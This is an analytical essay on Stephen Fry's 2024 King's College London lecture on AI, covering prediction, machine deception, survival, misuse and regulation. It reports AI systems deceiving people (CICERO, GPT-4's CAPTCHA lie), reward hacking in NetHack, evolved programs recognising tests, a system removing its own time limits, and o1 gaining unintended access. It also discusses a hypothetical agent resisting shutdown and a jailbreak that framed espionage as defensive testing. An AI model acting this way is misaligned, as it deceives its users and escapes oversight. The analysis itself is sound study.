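# Stephen Fry's 2024 King's College London lecture "AI: A Means to an End or a Means to Our End?"

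## The lecture and its opening argument about predicting technology

On 12 September 2024, the English actor, writer and broadcaster Stephen Fry gave a public lecture on artificial intelligence (AI) at King's College London, and he published the text later that month. He argued that people are bad at predicting how a technology will affect them, and gave his own early faith in social media as an example. He said that AI systems already deceive people, but he saw the greed of the states, companies and criminals who misuse them as the more urgent danger. He adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that governments regulate AI as they regulate money. He closed with an appeal from Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's manifesto on nuclear weapons, "remember your humanity and forget the rest".

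### The evening at King's and the published text

The lecture took place on a Thursday evening in the Great Hall on the Strand campus of King's College London. It opened "Living Well With Technology", a series of talks and publications from the Digital Futures Institute at King's, which treats problems usually left to engineers as human and social ones. King's offered free tickets and scheduled the start for half past six, with introductions by Marion Thain, the institute's director and a professor of culture and technology, and Marcus Weldon, the thirteenth president of Bell Labs. A conversation between Fry and Weldon followed the lecture. Fry held the audience's attention for over an hour, according to *He's A National Treasure*, an eyewitness report in the student newspaper Roar News.

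The lecture appears under three titles. King's advertised it as "AI: The means to an end or a means to the end?", while Fry published it as "AI: A Means to an End or a Means to Our End?", which makes it clearer that the second "end" is humanity's. King's College London's *AI development should not be left to tech companies* (2024), the university's account of the lecture, uses the advertised title under a photograph and a hybrid of the two in the text.

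Fry published the text of the lecture on his Substack newsletter. His subtitle, which RethinkingLife (2025) copied to the forum Mumsnet in *Stephen Fry on AI's Ability to Manipulate and Mislead (Pshaw)*, confirms the lecture's date and occasion. The text was online by 30 September 2024, when TidBITS, a publication about Apple computers, recommended it in *AI* (2024). King's posted a video of the full lecture alongside its own report.

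Fry spells AI as "Ai" throughout the published text. In a postscript, which the designer Daniel Benneworth-Gray quotes in PRINT's *Meanwhile*, he explains that a capital I is easy to mistake for a small l in sans serif typefaces, so "AI" looks like the name Al. He asks how Al Pacino feels when he reads that "Al is a threat to humanity". Fry expected his campaign to fail, but it persuaded at least Weldon, who lowercased both letters in homage in *Reflections*, his written response to the lecture.

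### Fry's earlier talks on technology

Fry has followed computing for longer than most public figures, though he is not a computer scientist, as he has told audiences. He bought his first computer in 1982 and used text-only bulletin boards and early online services for the rest of that decade. He later wrote a technology column for the *Guardian*, "Dork Talk". According to Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All"* (2024), he claimed in the first instalment that he had owned the second Macintosh sold in Europe and that the novelist Douglas Adams had bought the first.

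Fry also knew Weldon. On 25 September 2017 he gave the Shannon Luminary Lecture at Bell Labs and discussed AI with Weldon on camera, according to Nokia Bell Labs' *Stephen Fry "The future of humanity and technology"*. By 2024 Weldon chaired the advisory council of the Digital Futures Institute, which probably helps explain the invitation. Boing Boing's *Stephen Fry's lecture on a hopeful, cautious, excited vision* (2017) described the Bell Labs talk as an attempt to reconcile despair at online bullying, greed and surveillance with the hopes people once had for the internet.

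Two other talks by Fry survive as transcripts, which show what was old and what was new in the 2024 lecture. On 28 May 2017, the 500th anniversary year of Martin Luther's protest against the Church, Fry (2017) spoke about reforming the internet at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. He called technology morally neutral, since printers had produced papal indulgences and then Luther's attack on them. He compared the internet to Pandora's jar, from which every human misery flew while hope stayed trapped inside. The real danger, he said, was "technophobic Canute-ism", after the king who is supposed to have ordered back the tide. He said that "No technology has ever been stopped", and his advice was to "Prepare".

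At CogX, a technology festival, Fry (2023) was gloomier. He played the audience a documentary narration in his own voice, then revealed that he had never recorded it. Someone had built the voice from his recordings of the seven Harry Potter novels without asking him. He now made AI an exception to his view that technology is neutral. He argued that a gun or a printing press needs no values, but people insist that an AI system have them, and authoritarian governments will build systems with values of their own. He looked to motoring, aviation and broadcasting as models for regulation, but doubted that any such rules would work abroad.

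Fry repeated much of this at King's, including the spelling joke, the confession about social media and the comparison between AI and the early motor car. He extended the comparison to fuel, saying that just as the car needed crude oil, made of microscopic scraps of ancient life, AI needs crude data, made of scraps of human writing, play and conversation. The comparison suits large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and so can write and converse. The main addition was the model for regulation. The comparison with money appears in neither the Hay nor the CogX transcript, and Fry did not call at either event for the public to put pressure on its leaders "from all sides", as he did at King's.

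### From a failed prediction to a general distrust

Fry told the audience, "I'm the chump who thought social media could save the world," according to King's College London. He had described that hope in more detail at Hay. When the social platforms grew up in the 2000s, he believed they would melt borders and end tribalism, racism and fear. His "joy was complete" when protesters in Tunisia and Egypt organised on Twitter during the Arab Spring, but then the trolls, extortionists and liars arrived. At CogX he said the illusion ended in 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election.

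Fry draws a general lesson from this mistake. He said at King's that people understand fairly well how a technology itself will develop, but are "decidedly hopeless" at predicting "how it changes us", as Roar News quoted him. AI is also still at an early stage, so nobody should put much trust in a judgement of it based on what it does today. The comparison with the car supports this conclusion. Fry had told the CogX audience that Carl Benz's first motor was smelly and unreliable, and that a sensible observer could have concluded it would never replace the horse. Nobody looking at it imagined motorways, motels or multi-storey car parks.

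Fry's argument rests on two different reasons to doubt predictions about technology, and someone could accept either one without the other. The Benz story is about a machine that improved beyond what its first critics could picture. In the social media story, the technology worked much as expected, connecting people across the world at almost no cost, but Fry misjudged the behaviour that followed.

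Fry's own forecasts fit the distinction fairly well. In 2017 he told the Hay audience that real-time spoken translation was not far off and that people would one day be unable to tell music written by machines from music written by humans. Both predictions have more or less come true. In the same lecture he said that the world had "passed Peak Trump" and that the president was on his way to "failed nullity", but Trump won a second term less than two months after the King's lecture. Fry also thought it almost certain that the law would soon treat social media companies as publishers, but Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gave them duties of a different kind. His forecast that Uber drivers would be redundant "in the very near future" falls somewhere in between, since a driverless taxi needs licences, insurers and willing passengers as well as good software. This handful of guesses by one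 man illustrates the distinction but doesn't establish it.

Fry himself supplied a counterexample. At Hay he read out a 1962 passage in which the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan forecast that electronic communication would return people to "a small world of tribal drums" and a "phase of panic terrors". Fry thought this prophetic, and said much the same of the science fiction writers, whose imaginations had "seen it all coming". So some people did foresee, decades ahead, how the technology would change its users, and "hopeless" is too strong. But there were plenty of forecasts, and at the time nobody had a dependable way of telling McLuhan's from Fry's. For anyone who has to decide what to do about AI now, that is nearly as bad as having no good forecasts.

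Fry's failure to predict how social media would turn out may have been more avoidable than he allows. He writes in the published text that AI will change how people work and communicate, as the petrol engine did, and asks whether it will also "change us". Martin LeFevre, a columnist on the New Zealand site Scoop, answers that technology has never changed human nature. He argues that social media could play on anger and envy only because they were already there, and that its algorithms did so to keep people engaged. If he is right, someone who looked in 2006 at how the platforms would make money might have forecast better than someone who, like Fry, looked at what they made possible. Anyone studying AI companies today could use the same method.

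### Whether the argument defeats Fry's own warnings

If people cannot foresee what a technology will do to them, it is fair to ask why anyone should listen to Fry on AI. His earlier optimism was wrong, and his current pessimism may be too. He partly concedes this. At CogX he reminded the audience that he was "utterly hopeless" as a prophet, like everybody else in the field, but he then made predictions for most of an hour. In the same talk he dismissed chatbots as "advanced autocorrect", and a few minutes later advised his listeners never to judge a new device by what it currently is.

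The objection weakens some of Fry's claims more than others. His examples count against confidence in predictions of how AI will change things, but not against the prediction that it will change a great deal. When he told the King's audience that there is "no corner of our lives" AI will not seep into, he was predicting the scale of the change and leaving the details open. Other warnings in the lecture concern things that AI systems and their owners have already done, so they depend on evidence rather than prediction. The objection applies most to his specific forecasts, such as the line Scoop quotes about people being left "coughing in the dust" like the horse and carriage.

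Whether ignorance about the future is a reason for caution is harder to settle. A precaution is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs its drawbacks, including any benefits it delays. Poor foresight makes both sides harder to estimate, but it does not make the harm any larger. At Hay, Fry listed benefits he expected from AI, including earlier diagnosis, faster drug development and better artificial limbs, and added that, judging by history, everything he said would be "an underestimation". Anyone who distrusts forecasts of AI has to allow that its benefits, too, may be larger than expected.

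To argue from ignorance to precaution, Fry also needs the premise that some of the harms would be much harder to undo than the rules meant to prevent them. If a government requires testing before a system goes on sale and the system turns out to be harmless, the public has lost some months and the developer some money, and the government can relax the rule. If the government requires nothing and the system does lasting damage, that damage may be impossible to undo. The story of Pandora's jar is about this kind of harm, although in 2017 Fry drew nearly the opposite moral from it. He argued then that the lid was already off, so it was best to leave it off and let hope fly out.

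With that premise added, the argument makes a good case for precautions that impose little burden and are easy to revise, such as testing, disclosure and monitoring, because they are worth having whether the forecasts prove too pessimistic or too optimistic. It makes a much weaker case for bans, or for any particular degree of strictness, because a burdensome rule that is hard to withdraw depends on a forecast being right.

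### The tide, the tsunami and the river

Fry has long described technology as water, but he changed the image shortly before the King's lecture. In a 2018 speech in Sydney, he warned of a "technological tsunami", as Stubley (2018) reported in *'No one cares what we think'* for the *Independent*. At CogX he asked the audience to picture a family building sandcastles with their backs to the sea while a wave gathered behind them. He was still using that picture in a talk in *The Conversation*, a series by the London church St Martin-in-the-Fields, which offered the talk online until 19 June 2024.

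At King's he spoke of a "creeping tide" instead, and according to Roar News he explicitly contrasted it with a tsunami. The published text also uses the image of slowly rising water. In a passage that Bownds (2024) quotes in *Steven Fry*, a post on his MindBlog, Fry wonders whether empathy is the last patch of dry land left to human beings "as the waters of Ai lap around our ankles". Reports that he warned of a tsunami match his earlier talks.

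A tsunami arrives all at once and people who see it coming can only run, whereas a tide leaves them time to act but rises so gradually that they can easily put off moving the deckchairs. The tide seems the more accurate picture of how a technology like the smartphone entered people's lives. However, it fits poorly with the argument about prediction, since few things in nature are as predictable as a tide. Nobody can turn a tide back, either, as Fry reminded the Hay audience with his remark about Canute.

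Perhaps for that reason, Fry also compared AI to a river. In Benneworth-Gray's paraphrase for PRINT, people must canalise, channel, sluice, dredge, dam and oversee it. Fry had used the image earlier at Hay, but there money, curiosity and computing power had swollen the river into flood, and people could only prepare. In the 2024 version, people can control the river but not stop it. This suits people who cannot see far ahead, because they can keep dredging and can open or close a sluice as the level changes.

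River engineers also make bad forecasts. Benneworth-Gray followed his paraphrase with a link to a piece on the unintended consequences of trying to change a river's course. A TidBITS reader responded to Fry by citing the Colorado River, which carved the Grand Canyon and no longer reliably reaches the sea.

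## Whether machines deceive, seek to survive and can share human feeling

Fry said that AI systems deceive people and will treat threats to their survival as obstacles. He also argued that people know something about human life that no machine can share. Experiments can partly test the claims about behaviour. The claim about feeling is harder to test, and Fry himself gave some of the best arguments against it.

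### Natural selection among machines

Fry discusses the survival of machines in terms of evolution. In the passage that Bownds quotes, he writes that people do not truly understand themselves, but they know about natural selection, "the gravity that drives our evolution", and are "already noticing that principle at work with machines". He seems to argue that selection acts on AI systems and favours those that tend to survive. Anything that endangers a system's survival is therefore "a threat or obstacle to be dealt with", as he puts it in the lines that RethinkingLife posted.

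The premise is loosely true. Developers copy their models, vary them, build on the ones that do well and drop the rest. But this is closer to plant breeding than to natural selection, and it favours whatever pleases developers and their customers. The seedless banana is widespread because people keep replanting it, and it does nothing to resist being dug up. A model can likewise survive without any drive to do so.

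In a video released before the lecture, Fry quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on how such a drive might arise. If AI systems compete with one another, Hinton said, "the ones with more sense of self-preservation will win", according to Open Culture. That would happen only if systems differed in how much they protect themselves, passed those differences on to their successors and gained from them. Developers would probably retrain or withdraw a model they caught resisting them, so selection could just as well favour docility. However, a model that resisted them unnoticed would also survive.

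An experiment with self-copying computer programs shows how selection can favour concealment. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues tried to block every mutation that sped up copying by testing each mutant in isolation and discarding the fast ones. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The programs had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers. The programs were simple and had no wish to live, but selection had given them behaviour that looks like a plan to survive.

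Another argument reaches Fry's conclusion without relying on selection. Almost any goal gives a system that plans ahead a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, since systems with very different goals converge on the same means. Suppose a food company tells an AI agent to keep a cold store below four degrees all weekend, and a technician plans to shut down the agent's server on Saturday. The agent could prefer a plan that stops the technician simply because it works out that the store will warm up without it, even if it does not value its own existence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also features in the video, said that people should worry about machines "not because they're conscious, but because they're competent".

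The example works only if the agent knows about the technician, has some means of interfering and has no overriding instruction to let people switch it off. But it explains Fry's word "obstacle" much better than natural selection does, because a goal explains why a particular system would treat a particular person as being in its way, while selection explains why some kinds of system are still around. Customers and regulators can influence selection by changing what the market rewards, but a single agent with a badly chosen goal could cause trouble even if AI systems weren't competing.

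### The program that relaunched itself

Fry said that AI systems had "already been seen modifying and unilaterally relaunching their own code". He was probably thinking of the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in August 2024, a month before the lecture. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the system as the first to automate the whole production of a scientific paper, at about $15 per paper. The system also reviews the results.

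Sakana's researchers explained in a blog post, quoted in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, that in one run the system edited its code so that the program repeatedly launched itself. Someone eventually had to step in. At other times, when its experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

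Fry's description is therefore accurate, but the explanation is fairly mundane. The coding tool inside the AI Scientist shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, as Jimmy Koppel points out in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. If the error is that time ran out, removing the time limit is an obvious fix, and apparently nobody had told the model to leave the limit alone. The model also seems to have relaunched the program because it misunderstood an instruction. The developers had told it that "we will run" a certain command after each change, and it seems to have taken this to mean that the change itself should run the command. The relaunching didn't help the program survive, because it kept launching copies of itself until a person had to intervene.

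OpenAI published a better example on the day of the lecture. While testing its o1 model, the company had asked it to break into a protected file, but a set-up mistake had put the file out of reach. The model got to the file through a badly configured part of the test computer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but said it "reflects key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Astral Codex Ten discounts this example too, since the testers had told a model to hack and had forgotten to exempt their own system. Still, the model gained unintended access because its task required it, much as the agent in the cold store might, and it was not protecting itself from anything.

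The blog's larger point is that mundane explanations like these are nearly always available. In 2010 it was easy to say that a dangerous AI would lie to users, do things its creators never wanted and edit its own code to gain power. AI systems have since done something like each of these, and each time the details have made it seem boring. An innocent explanation shows that a system had no sinister plan, but the behaviour may still be unsafe, as when an agent removes a limit just to clear an error message.

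### What counts as deception

To support his claim about deception, Fry quoted a 2024 survey in the journal *Patterns*. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) had released an earlier version as *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome "other than the truth". A system can meet this definition without beliefs or intentions, so Fry does not need to show that any machine is conscious. The test is whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human.

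The survey's most detailed case is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta tried to make it "largely honest and helpful", but Park and colleagues examined its game records and found that it was neither. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. It had made the plan with Germany first, so it had not simply changed its plan after making the promise to England. It won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. On another occasion, after it went down for ten minutes, CICERO told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

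In another case the Alignment Research Center, a group that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the task of hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A human tester had given it several hints, but nobody had suggested that it lie.

These cases differ in how much they prove. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so it is not very surprising that a strong player betrays people. CICERO is worrying because its developers tried to prevent betrayal and failed. The survey also reports a test in which a burglar asks which room holds an expensive object, and GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98.33 per cent of the time. But the researchers had told the model that it wanted to stop the theft, so the result measures its skill at deception more than any inclination to deceive.

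The definition also covers some very simple behaviour. OpenAI researchers used human approval to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp the ball. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no awareness of the person judging it, but they still count this as deception. They also count chatbots repeating common myths from their training text, though they accept that some readers will disagree about that case. Such a broad definition is useful to a regulator, who cares more about the false belief than its cause, but it helps less in judging Fry's list of machines "deceiving, manipulating, cheating, concealing, flattering and tricking", because those words suggest deliberate deceit.

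Two phrases in the passage Fry quoted are also misleading. It says the systems learned to deceive "from their self-training", which overstates their role. Meta chose the examples that taught CICERO to negotiate, and human reviewers rewarded the robot hand. The passage also mentions "cheating the safety test", which suggests that a chatbot fooled its inspectors. In the 2023 version, the survey's example is the experiment with self-copying programs. Wilke and colleagues were studying how organisms cope with mutations, and their test had nothing to do with safety. It is still the survey's clearest case, outside a game, of deception helping the deceiver to survive, so it suits Fry's argument from natural selection better than he may have realised.

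A later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition from research on animal deception. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds without intending to, so researchers using this definition can study machine deception without first deciding whether machines have minds. But the survey concludes that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so when outside conditions trigger it. This claim is hard to test because anyone can explain away an honest answer by saying the incentive was too weak.

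### Deception that nobody was looking for

Fry's video had also mentioned an AI system that traded shares on inside information and then lied about it. This was apparently an experiment in which researchers told a model to act as a stock trader in a simulated company. Dharna and colleagues mostly exclude such staged tests from their collection. They are interested in systems that surprised researchers who were working on something else. They describe 26 cases, 16 of which the scientists involved recounted for the first time.

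In one of them, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in the dungeons of NetHack, a computer game from 1987. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent was recorded as succeeding 40 per cent of the time. The researchers then discovered that it never went down. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster kept changing appearance. Eventually a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program recorded a success. The researchers had based the agent's rewards on a language model's judgements of what counts as progress in the game. They suspected that this made the agent explore better and so find a loophole that weaker agents had missed.

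Another case is closer to ordinary dishonesty. To build an archive of programming puzzles covering every combination of skills, researchers had one language model write the puzzles and a second label the skills each puzzle required. When they started the system with only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments claiming that its puzzles needed skills they did not. The second model copied the claims into its labels, which made the archive look far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the second model.

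Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying, but the first model may not have known that its comments were false. The system used a form of evolutionary search, which keeps whatever fills a gap in the archive and builds on it, and false comments filled gaps. Fry's principle of selection applied here, with language models in place of the simple programs of 2001. Selection favoured good scores, however, and the models were not trying to survive.

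Models may recognise the tests used to check for such behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic tested its Claude 3 Opus model by hiding a sentence about pizza toppings in documents about programming and careers. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or a test. A system that can recognise a test may behave differently during one, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Reading a model's written reasoning may help, though Dharna and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Korbak and colleagues that this safeguard is fragile because it becomes less reliable as developers use more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results.

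People collect anecdotes because they are surprising, so these cases cannot show how often AI systems mislead people. They do show that a system can mislead people when nobody has asked it to or designed a test to provoke it, so Fry's claim about deception has more support now than it had in 2024. They give much less support to his claim about survival, because every system was pursuing a score or an assigned task.

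Fry warned about deception and self-preservation but treated neither as the main danger. He considered misuse by the three Cs, his name for countries, corporations and criminals, a greater danger than anything machines do on their own. But the machine faults he named in that comparison, as TidBITS quotes it, were "bias, hallucination, drift and overfitting". These are mostly ordinary errors, and they don't include deception or self-preservation.

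### What a reader of Wilfred Owen knows

Fry's argument about feeling starts with the First World War. He writes that an AI system may know more about the war than all human historians put together, including every detail of every battle. But he claims to "know more about it" because he has read Wilfred Owen's poems and *All Quiet on the Western Front* and seen Stanley Kubrick's film *Paths of Glory*. Through them, he says, he can smell the gas and feel the comradeship and the fear. He argues that being conscious gives him access to other conscious people's experiences, while a machine can collect the same words but cannot "relate to" them.

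But Fry wasn't in the trenches either. He learned about them from books and a film, which a machine can also process. If he knows something a machine doesn't, it must come from what he brings to those sources, such as his own bodily experience of cold and fear. It's also unclear whether he knows more about the war or just knows it in a different way. All three of his sources present the war as a horror and a waste. A reader who had started with Ernst Jünger's *Storm of Steel*, a memoir by a German officer who found much of the fighting exhilarating, might feel just as sure they knew what the war meant.

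Fry then questions his own argument. He writes that psychopaths can feign empathy convincingly and that machines will do the same "very soon". Ordinary people also feign it whenever they smile and nod at a bore. Much of human life, he suggests, is performance, and "the masks conceal only other masks". Language may not set people apart from machines either. Hardly anyone was taught the difference between sauntering and swaggering. People pick it up from context, which Fry compares to the way a large language model uses statistical patterns in text.

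Having a feeling, understanding it and imitating it are three different things. A baby in pain feels it but hardly understands it. A doctor who has never had a migraine may understand migraines very well, and an actor can imitate one convincingly without knowing much about them. Fry's claim about the war depends on the machine lacking feeling, however much it understands, because a historian with no talent for sympathy could still understand a great deal about why soldiers were afraid. His warning that machines "will fool us" requires only that they imitate feeling, so it would hold whether or not any machine ever felt anything.

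His concessions therefore weaken the contrast between people and machines less than he seems to think. They show that people often produce the right words and gestures without the matching emotion, but not that people have no emotions. Someone who nods politely at a bore may feel no sympathy, but does feel bored. Similarly, children may learn "saunter" from context, but the context usually includes people walking about, not just other words. Fry doesn't prove the other half of the contrast, because he calls the machine "sociopathic" and assumes that it feels nothing.

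Fry put the point more clearly in *Stephen Fry*, a later interview with Steinbauer-Lewis for the magazine Philosophy Now. He said that "the real difference, so far as I can tell, is that we feel", because people experience the world through their bodies. He also described telling a chatbot that he had been to a friend's funeral. It replied that it was sorry, but when he asked if it really was, it answered that it was a machine and could not feel sorrow. Fry told it that people's condolences were often just as formulaic.

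The chatbot's candour is poor evidence of what it feels. Astral Codex Ten recalls that around 2004 many philosophers thought a computer that claimed to be conscious, without being deliberately programmed to, was probably conscious. Versions of GPT without the company's filters constantly produce such claims, and people dismiss them as imitation. If these claims are worthless as evidence because a model can copy them from human writing, a filtered model's polite denial is hardly better evidence.

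### Weldon's reply

In his written response to Fry, Weldon takes up a different question, whether machines can emulate people. He says that intelligence has three components: taking in information from several sources, reaching an essential understanding of it and producing something original and valuable. He also divides human intelligence into cognitive, emotional, practical and creative kinds. Until recently he thought machines would do well at the cognitive kind but lag behind at the others because they have no human experience. Examples collected by the historian Yuval Noah Harari changed his mind. He now thinks machines will probably be able to emulate people in every respect, well enough that nobody can tell the difference.

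Weldon does not conclude that machines will have the full set of human intelligences. Following Harari, he calls theirs "alien intelligence" because it reaches similar results by non-human means. This does not contradict Fry's claim about the war. Weldon defines emotional intelligence partly as the ability to use one's own emotions, so a machine without emotions could only emulate it. There is also some tension in his account, because he says that understanding separates real intelligence from mechanically turning inputs into outputs, but then sets understanding aside and asks only whether the outputs look human. That question is reasonable for someone worried about fraud or manipulation, but answering it does not settle whether a machine can know what the war meant.

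Weldon is less convincing when he says that the reasoning of such machines will be "inherently impenetrable", a danger he hopes to address with transparency rules. Reasoning can be alien to us and still be readable. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers found a pattern inside a language model that tracked truthfulness. When they strengthened the pattern, the model gave a true answer even though they had told it to lie, and when they weakened it, the model gave a false answer to an honest question. This falls far short of fully explaining how the model reasons, but it gives investigators a place to start.

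There are already signs that machines can move people by imitating feeling. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* argues that machines which behave as if they had feelings seem alive enough for people to bond with them. It also cites experiments in which people cooperated more with machines that hid what they were. The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. *Empathy AI in healthcare* accepts that people may find comfort in a chatbot that is always available, but warns that simulated empathy can be dangerous for those who confide vulnerable thoughts only to a machine, since the machine may fail to challenge harmful beliefs or recognise a crisis.

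Fry's comparison with psychopaths fits this evidence in one respect, since listeners respond to a show of sympathy whether or not the speaker feels it. But a psychopath feigns sympathy for his own ends, whereas a chatbot's designers are the ones who gain from its manner when it offers condolences.

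## Misuse by countries, corporations and criminals, and the proposal to regulate AI like money

Fry considers people's misuse of AI "a greater and more urgent problem" than the machines' own errors. In the passage TidBITS quotes, he blames the three Cs: countries with their "paranoias, enmities and pride", corporations with their "unaccountable rapacity", and criminals. He says greed for power, status, money or control unites them, and with "We are the danger" he includes his audience in the blame.

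### Drilling for data

Fry compares personal data with crude oil, partly as a complaint about corporations. In passages that PRINT quotes, he says people have "freely dropped" their writing and conversation into the sediment, and "the eager Rockefellers of today's big tech" drill for it, refine it and sell it back to them.

The refining half of the comparison works well, since a billion old forum posts are of little use until a company trains a model on them. The drilling half is weaker. Oil is gone once somebody burns it, but a writer whose essay a company copies still has the essay, though she may lose payment, a say in the matter and some of her readers. People also didn't give up all of this data freely. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, after an American judge found that it had built a library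 from pirated copies. The same judge held that training a model on books, the equivalent of refining, was fair use.

According to GMX's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk branded 'worst polluters in human history'*, Fry made a related charge against Facebook, saying its early algorithms were designed to "maximise engagement" and ended up amplifying anger, shock and horror. If he is right, this could have happened without anyone at the company wanting an angrier public. The company wanted people to stay on the site, and the software promoted whatever kept them there. This complicates Fry's ranking, because the case involves both a greedy owner and a machine pursuing its target in a harmful way.

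### A spy, a company and a thief

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The operators told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The same month, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least seventeen organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and some ransom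 demands exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic can report only the misuse it catches on its own product, so its reports are weak evidence of how common such crimes are. But they do show that states and criminals use AI in the way Fry feared.

The three Cs also overlap. The journalist John Naughton wrote in Memex 1.1's *Wednesday 26 February, 2025* (2025) that American technology companies had become "inextricably bound into government". A foreign government that wanted to regulate hate speech on X might now face Donald Trump's anger. This is a problem for anyone who hopes countries will restrain corporations.

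### Greed, fear and the ranking

Greed explains the extortionist completely and Meta fairly well, but it explains rivalry between states less well. A government that wants nothing from its neighbours may still build AI weapons because it cannot be sure what they are building, and the neighbours may build more in response. Fear can drive this race even if neither side is greedy. Fry half acknowledges this when he lists "paranoias" among the faults of countries, but he then counts the desire for control as a kind of greed, which makes the term so broad that it covers almost any motive.

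A fine or a prison sentence can make greed unprofitable, but it does not reassure a government that fears attack, which needs some way to check what its rival is doing.

Several writers share Fry's view that misuse deserves attention first. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warns against letting apocalyptic predictions distract from harms already under way, such as biased policing and hiring. Kenan Malik's *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024) goes further, and first appeared in the *Observer* under a headline accusing technology giants of inciting existential fears "to evade scrutiny". Both assume that worrying about catastrophe draws attention away from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with experiments on more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe,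 but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is reassuring about the public, but lawmakers working on a single bill may be less able to attend to both.

Misuse and machine faults affect each other, and faults can sometimes limit misuse. During the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and Anthropic noted that such hallucinations were an obstacle to fully automated attacks. Fry ranks hallucination below misuse, but here it protected the victims, and more reliable models will remove that protection. Corporate misuse can also cause faults, because a company in a hurry tests less. Fry complained at King's that corporations care more about what AI can do than about its safety. If he is right, their greed is one reason AI systems malfunction.

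Fry's ranking is therefore a sensible guide to what the police and regulators should do first, but it doesn't hold up as a division of the subject into two separate problems.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

Fry's remedy comes from Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher of mind, who died in April 2024. In May 2023 Dennett published an essay in the *Atlantic* about what he called counterfeit people, AI systems that pass as human without being identified as AI. He argued that societies have always punished forgers of money severely because forgery undermines trust, and that anybody can now forge a person. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* includes an extract in which he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and added that, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce.

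Dennett's argument depends on the intentional stance, an idea he had worked on since 1971. Taking this stance means predicting and explaining what something does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. People do this automatically with anything that talks sensibly, and Dennett considered the habit "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Whoever controls a machine that talks convincingly can therefore win trust the machine has not earned. Dennett feared that, over millions of conversations, citizens would either let the machines talk them into bad policies or stop paying attention altogether. Either way, they could no longer give the informed consent he thought democracy depends on.

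Some readers thought Dennett was inconsistent to call chatbots counterfeit people, since he held that a system has beliefs whenever it is useful to treat it as having them. But as a commenter on Daily Nous pointed out, Dennett never held that everything with beliefs is a person. It may be useful to treat a chess program as wanting to protect its queen, but that doesn't give it any claim to be somebody's friend.

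Dennett wanted the law to ban making or "passing along" counterfeit people, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who removed the watermarks that would identify them. Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* reports that he favoured life in prison, and complains that it was unclear what he wanted to punish. The sensible reading is that ChatGPT is counterfeit only when somebody presents it as a human, so the offence would be concealing that it is a machine.

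### From forgery to money itself

Fry credits Dennett with the comparison between AI and money, but Dennett's *Atlantic* essay compares only the use of AI to impersonate people with counterfeiting. Fry compares AI as a whole with money, as an invention that disrupts nearly everything. Roar News reports that he wanted governments to regulate AI as strictly and as "multilaterally" as money, which extends Dennett's proposal from impostors to the whole technology.

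In the published text, Fry rejects radio, cars, the internet and nuclear weapons as models for regulating AI. A year earlier, at CogX, he still recommended motoring and broadcasting. The change makes sense. A radio station needs a frequency, which a government can ration, and a car is a single object with a number plate and a driver. Nuclear weapons have very few owners and no everyday use. The internet is everywhere, like AI, but it is mostly an example of what happens when rules come late. Money is as widespread as AI, is useful to honest people and criminals alike, crosses borders easily, and works only while people trust it.

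Strict regulation of money covers banks as well as forgers. A bank must have a licence, hold capital against losses, check who its customers are and let inspectors read its books. Governments coordinate much of this. A committee in Basel sets capital standards that national regulators write into their own rules, and an international task force publishes lists of countries that are lax about money laundering. A 1929 treaty commits its members to punish the forging of foreign money as severely as the forging of their own. France pressed for the treaty after Hungarian nationalists, helped by their country's chief of police, forged thousand-franc notes.

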